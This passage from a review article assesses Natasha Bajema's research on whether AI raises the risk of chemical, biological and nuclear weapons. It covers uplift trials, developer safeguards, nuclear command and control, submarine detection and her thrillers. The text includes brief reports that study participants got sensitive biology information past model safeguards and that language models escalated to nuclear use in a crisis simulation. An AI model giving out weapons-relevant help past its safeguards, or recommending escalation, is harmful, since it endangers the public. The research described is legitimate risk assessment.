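Stendall wanted developers to test models thoroughly before release and scientists to be trained in AI and chemical security. He also called for regulation of AI agents that do chemistry and for stronger safety norms among developers of open-source models. His findings show that safeguards in 2024 were patchy, but not that an untrained person could have used the answers, the point on which Bajema's respondents were most skeptical.

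Other specialists are closer to Stendall. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* reports on a meeting of about 50 invited experts, whose main message on AI was that freely available planning software can let people with limited knowledge of chemistry make substances that only professionals could make before. It adds that the same software could speed up the treatment of victims. Jogalekar (2025), in *The Sarin shortcut*, makes a smaller claim, that AI makes the misuse of nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable." He attributes the lack of publicly documented amateur attempts to controls on the ingredients rather than a shortage of know-how. If he is right, chemical advice alone removes the lesser obstacle, and Bajema and Zarka's judgment that AI may lower the barrier only "marginally" is hard to distinguish from his. They differ mostly over how much a marginal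 change matters when an attack could kill many people.

### What the trials found

The most direct test of Bajema's view on biology is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices a series of practical laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from genetic data. Roughly half could use AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet.

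Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In growing cells, for example, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

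The trial supports Bajema's assessment. Months of help from good models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, as her respondents would have predicted. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and participants with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic change by mid-2025 but weak evidence against a gradual one.

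Tests that need no laboratory have had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult written and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which expert scores existed. The models often did even better alone. About 90 percent of the participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

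The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar finding in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It estimated that novices with AI were nearly five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for a demanding virology procedure. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many of the kind that people usually learn to solve through experience. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent on the test.

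These results suggest that Bajema's account of tacit knowledge is incomplete. Some of what specialists had called tacit is advice that a model can give in words, such as what probably went wrong with an experiment. The rest seems to be manual skill, and the laboratory trial found little improvement in that. The study's rule of thumb, that people who need AI to answer basic questions could not act on the answers, still fits most of the novices in that trial. It fits less well for trained scientists outside a weapons program, who have the manual skill and lack only specialized advice. Nobody has published a trial of comparable size on such scientists, although Bajema and Zarka's table lists them among those who gain most.

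### Safeguards, and the case that barriers have fallen

Developers added safeguards before the laboratory results were available. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a small trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous, so it added filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers and tightened security around the model. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

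Such precautions are consistent with Bajema's skepticism, because a company can guard against a possibility it considers unlikely. But if the filters work, analysts can learn little from the absence of attacks about what an unfiltered model could do. Filters also protect only models that a company runs on its own computers, since people who download an open model can remove them. Stendall's concern about open-source norms is therefore more pressing now than when Bajema interviewed him.

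Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson make the opposing case most forcefully in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, published in *Time* in February 2026. Hersman is a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which sponsored Bajema's study, and Nelson is a biosecurity specialist. They begin with Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, who took a container of test tubes to a briefing next to the White House in 2023. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic "if properly assembled," and Casagrande said a chatbot had told him what he needed. Hersman and Nelson argue that the episode illustrates how rapidly AI has "collapsed the barriers" to engineering such weapons.

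The episode is much weaker evidence than the trials. Casagrande was an expert who could tell good advice from bad, and he had not assembled anything, which is the step where most of Hong and colleagues' novices failed. Such a demonstration can persuade officials that a chatbot provides too much information, but it doesn't measure what a beginner could do with that information.

Hersman and Nelson's priorities, however, are close to Bajema's. They think the field focuses too much on a single scenario, the "lone wolf" who makes a pandemic virus, and neglects states, terrorist groups, chemical weapons and explosives. Some companies publish tests of whether their models could help someone cause a pandemic but don't give equivalent details for chemical attacks. A biological test cannot stand in for a chemical one, because the technical steps are different. Hersman and Nelson also point out that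 companies lack the classified intelligence needed to judge real threats, while governments lack the companies' knowledge of their models and of suspicious users. They propose partnerships in which people with security clearances could see both kinds of information. This proposal is more specific than Bajema's 2018 suggestion to explore public-private partnerships.

### What would change the verdict

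Bajema and Zarka name three developments that could make AI's effect on WMD much larger. The first is combining AI with robots, possibly humanoid ones, that can do hands-on work. Part of this already exists. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed and interpreted more than 36,000 small experiments in an automated laboratory and had cut the cost of making a protein by about 40 percent. People still prepared and loaded the materials, and the equipment belonged to a company that can decide whom it serves. A general-purpose robot that could replace a skilled technician in an ordinary room would matter much more for proliferation, because its user would not need such a company's approval.

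The second development is mastery of the basic laws of physics, biology and chemistry. Models now do better than many specialists on written tests, but they still can't reliably predict how biological systems will behave. King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models*, used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. This was an advance, but it also shows how much researchers still depend on laboratory tests to find out which of a model's designs work.

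The third development, AI that advances science by itself, has gone furthest. During 2026 AI systems proved results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that researchers had been unable to prove for decades. A proof needs no materials and a computer can check it, but discoveries in biology and chemistry require experiments, so progress there depends partly on the automated laboratories in the first development. Bajema and Zarka list the three developments separately, but for biological and chemical weapons the combination matters more than any one of them.

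Yong-Bee Lim, one of Bajema's 2018 co-authors, has since led a broader project on AI and global risks that drew on workshops with more than 300 people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) accepts that AI that helps analyze biological data may also lower barriers to harmful experiments, and advises policymakers to ask whether decisive evidence will arrive in time to act on it. The laboratory trial illustrates why this matters, since it tested models from mid-2025 and its results came out in early 2026, when developers had already released more capable ones.

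## Nuclear command, submarine stealth, and her novels and podcasts

Nine countries already have nuclear weapons, and for them AI matters less as a way to build a bomb than as an influence on whether they use one. This is Bajema and Zarka's main example of a danger that has been neglected because attention has gone to biology. They also worry that nuclear specialists, whose field changes slowly, may grow complacent about the rapid changes in AI.

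Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack, decide on a response and transmit the orders. In the United States, satellites and radars watch for missile launches, officers assess whether a warning is real, and advisers brief the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes this decision as the end of a long process that depends on many connected systems, though people often imagine it as a single dramatic choice. Leaders would have days or weeks to decide in some crises, but only minutes under launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land.

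### Where AI can enter

AI could help at several points before the decision. In early warning, a model can help classify what sensors detect. It can also combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single picture (data fusion). In decision support, it can compare possible responses faster than a staff could. None of these uses gives a machine the power to launch, but each affects what the decision-maker believes is happening.

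Bajema and Zarka write that several nuclear-armed states are already testing or using AI in critical parts of command and control, such as early warning and targeting. They do not name the states or describe the systems, so the claim is hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command, Control, and Communications Systems* offers some support for the United States, reporting that AI is already entering some components. The country is also replacing or modernizing nearly all its strategic nuclear forces, at an estimated cost of at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years. The Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon body, goes much further and attributes fast, opaque new systems to all nine nuclear powers. That is hard to establish for countries as secretive as Israel and North Korea.

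The best-known example of a misleading warning is from 1983, when a Soviet system reported an American missile attack that was not happening. As Erin Dumbacher recounts in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He reasoned partly that a real attack would not begin with only a handful of missiles. That judgment came from his general understanding of war and could not have come from the sensor data.

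An AI system might avoid the error of 1983 but make others. Nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train such a system on tests, exercises and simulations. By the reasoning in Bajema's primer, AI is least reliable on just this kind of problem. An officer with a few minutes to decide may still defer to a high-confidence answer. Bajema and Zarka add that false information about a rival's capabilities or intentions could lead to misinterpretation and unintended escalation, and AI makes such information easier to produce.

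Other specialists see a possible benefit. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early warning and surveillance could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation if it gave leaders more time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants states to use it for that purpose but fears they will rush to automate and respond faster. The disagreement is mostly about what governments would do with the extra time. A government is safer if it uses the time to check the warning, but not if it plans to fire sooner, which may also make its rivals feel they have to speed up.

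Researchers at King's College London tested a more extreme use in early 2026. They gave three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) the roles of national leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis, with intelligence assessments, a chain of command and options for escalation. The models often escalated to using nuclear weapons. No government is known to have given a chatbot that role, so the experiment reveals little about early warning. It is more relevant to decision support, where a similar model might recommend options to a real leader.

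Bajema and Zarka give another risk only one entry in a table, but it deserves more attention. As states bring AI into their nuclear forces, they will digitize more classified information, and intruders could use AI to help steal it. Much of the study's reassurance about nuclear proliferation depends on good weapons data staying out of reach. Modernization could make that data easier to obtain, much as Bajema feared in 2018 when she asked what A. Q. Khan could have done with digital blueprints.

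### Commitments on human control

Bajema and Zarka want international norms for AI in nuclear systems, with agreement on "meaningful human control," ways to verify it and measures to keep crises stable. This is a fairly common position. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, also puts human control first among its five principles.

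The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House would like all nuclear-armed states to join that agreement or, failing that, their leaders to make separate statements. Neither commitment covers Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, and neither has any means of verification. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* argues that Beijing is building the capabilities while declining to define the limits.

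The three-country pledge is the more useful of the two because it covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the order itself. A president who sees only what a model has selected has only limited control over the final choice. But the broader pledge is also harder to verify, because inspectors can't check how another country's software ranks warnings as easily as they can count missiles. Diplomats also have less to build on since New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Participants in discussions held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said its end might take the world into unknown territory.

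Bajema had led projects at the Council on Strategic Risks on emerging technologies and nuclear decision-making, on the links between nuclear energy, security and climate change, and on the long-term effects of nuclear weapons use, according to CNS. Her lab studied how risks from different fields make one another worse, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Natasha Bajema* (2021). That approach suits nuclear decision-making because advances in a field as remote as ocean sensing can change how long a president thinks it is safe to wait.

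### Can submarines still hide?

A country that keeps its missiles in silos may fear losing them unless it fires before an attack lands. If it also has missile submarines hidden at sea, it can wait, because some of them would survive to retaliate. Bajema explained this in a July 2022 *IEEE Spectrum* article, which the blog post *Will AI Remove Submarine Stealth?* (2022) quotes at length. Because mutually assured destruction depends on the ability to retaliate, she warned that a technology that made submarines easy to find could "undermine the peace of the world." She cited an Australian study's estimate that this might happen as early as 2050. A submarine entering service in 2022 should still be at sea in 2082, so navies may be paying for submarines that will lose their stealth long before they retire.

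She returned to the subject in *Rewriting the Rules of Submarine Stealth* (2024), which Foreign Policy and *IEEE Spectrum* produced together. To find a submarine, sensors first pick up a possible one, and analysts then compare it with known signatures, the patterns that each class of submarine gives off. Noise matters most, but heat, magnetism and the wake can also reveal a submarine. Bryan Clark, a naval expert at the Hudson Institute, told Bajema that physics and cost now make it hard to build much quieter submarines. Meanwhile, detection keeps improving as sensor networks spread. Quantum sensors may register fainter disturbances, and AI can find patterns in weak signals that a human analyst would probably miss.

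Many of the experts she consulted were unconcerned. Scott Minium, a former commander at a US submarine squadron in Guam, pointed out that AI can identify a submarine only if it knows what to look for, so a crew that changes its boat's acoustic signature might confuse the software. This matches the primer's argument about data and counts against Bajema's own statement that AI can "easily" spot a passing submarine. Navies could also use underwater drones as decoys, or sabotage an enemy's sensors and feed them false data. Clark thinks the old hide-and-seek is becoming a contest over collecting and interpreting sensor data.

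Bajema reports both views without really choosing between them. She asks whether AUKUS, the deal under which Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain, still makes sense. Several of the objections she collects are unrelated to stealth. American yards were building an average of 1.2 nuclear-powered submarines a year, but the deal requires at least two. Newer non-nuclear submarines can stay underwater for 30 to 40 days and cost several billion dollars less each. Australia would also become the first country without nuclear weapons to operate submarines with weapons-grade material, setting an awkward precedent for the nonproliferation regime.

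AUKUS, however, concerns attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines. An enemy that finds an attack submarine may sink it, but to prevent retaliation, the enemy would have to find nearly all of a country's missile submarines at about the same time. From Beijing's point of view, the AUKUS boats are part of the threat to deterrence. Jamie Kwong of the Carnegie Endowment told Bajema that they could put China's missile submarines at risk, but George Moore, a scientist at CNS, doubted there were enough boats to follow each Chinese submarine out of port.

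Later research is more skeptical about transparent oceans. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found that detection improves only when AI is applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. He calls the gain "evolutionary rather than revolutionary," almost the same verdict Bajema and Zarka reached on AI and WMD. He considers a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades highly unlikely.

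American missile submarines are hard to find partly because they can use tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean. Stefanick (2025) expects that hunting them would take enormous military spending with a very uncertain result. An attacker that detects a submarine still has to track it and hit it at great depth, which CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* describes as a significant technical barrier. Climate change may also help submarines hide. NATO scientists have modeled how warmer surface water bends sound downward, which could sharply reduce sonar range in parts of the North Atlantic and western Pacific, according to Environmental Health News' *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*.

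Some engineers disagree. Asia Times reports that David Stupples, a professor of electronic and radio engineering in London, thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. Chinese articles have claimed that a networked system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, reply that this would take many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the submarines' signatures.

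Sanchez's argument is probably the stronger one for the American fleet. Smaller fleets have less margin. Britain and France may each have only one missile submarine on patrol at a time. Chinese and Russian boats tend to stay closer to home, where there is less sea to search. A government that merely suspects its submarines are vulnerable could also come to rely more on launch on warning, and so on early-warning systems and whatever AI they contain, even if the threat never arrives.

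### The novels and podcasts

Bajema also writes thrillers and runs a publishing and production company, Nuclear Spin Cycle. CNS describes her novel *Rescind Order* as a technothriller about future AI risks for nuclear war, and she has written a pilot screenplay for a series on the climate effects of such a war. A novelist writing about AI in nuclear command has to decide details that a policy paper can leave vague, such as how long the president has to decide, who can cancel an order and what the machine does if nobody answers. Bajema and Zarka's recommendation on human control specifies none of these.

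*Bionic Bug* (2018) is closer to her work on biological weapons. The novel is set in Washington in October 2027, according to its library record. Lara Kingsley, a private investigator, sees her best friend drop dead at a baseball game. According to BestThrillers' *Bionic Bug, One of the Year's Best Thrillers*, a swarm of drones had descended on the stadium. Her investigation involves remote-controlled beetles, gene editing and the dark web, and leads her to a rogue scientist who plans to release a biological weapon on the capital. She has to decide whether to stop him or ask for his help in solving the murder.

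The novel and the 2018 policy paper both feature a stadium, a swarm and a biological weapon, but they differ in who makes the weapon and whether the police can trace the attack. The terrorists in the paper apparently make their virus without any special training, whereas the villain of the novel is a scientist. The novel is more plausible by the standards of Bajema's later study, in which trained scientists gain much more from AI than novices do. The police in the paper have no leads, while Kingsley finds a trail to follow. A mystery needs clues, whereas a warning about gaps in the nonproliferation regime works better without them, so neither version is evidence of how easy such an attack would be to trace.

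Bajema turned the novel into a podcast. Each episode starts with technology news, followed by a chapter and then the technical background. This format usefully separates what she invented from what already exists. On *Authors of Mass Destruction*, she interviews writers and experts for an audience of thriller writers, and she discussed the stadium attack there in 2019. *Radioactive Road Trippin'* is a travel show meant to teach the public about nuclear risks.

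Other specialists also use fiction this way. P. W. Singer, one of the experts in her submarine article, co-wrote *Ghost Fleet*, a thriller in which China and Russia learn to track American nuclear submarines by their radiation. The Center for Global Security Research, part of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, published the novel *Above Scorched Skies* (2024), which opens with a prologue on why a weapons laboratory would publish fiction.

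Fiction lets a reader follow who knows what at each moment in a chain of events and notice where a procedure fails, which is hard to do with a table of trends. It is a poor guide to likelihood, because a story can be built on an improbable event. In its review of Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, the Arms Control Association acknowledges that her premise, an irrational leader who attacks without a clear reason, may be highly unlikely. The reviewer still thinks it is fair to point out that deterrence is vulnerable to things nobody controls.

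Detail can also mislead by making a scenario seem more likely. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters who were asked about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those asked about the break alone, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them. Readers could make the same mistake with the stadium attack. Each added detail makes the attack easier to picture but adds something else that has to go right. If an attack required five steps and each had an even chance of success, it would succeed about 3 percent of the time.

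This may be why Bajema and Zarka write that they looked at near-term developments "rather than engage in speculative scenario building." But their workshop also asked experts to imagine plausible scenarios. A group of specialists who start from current trends will probably catch more errors than a novelist working alone. Yet the trends they published don't include probabilities either, so a reader can't tell how likely the experts thought each one was.
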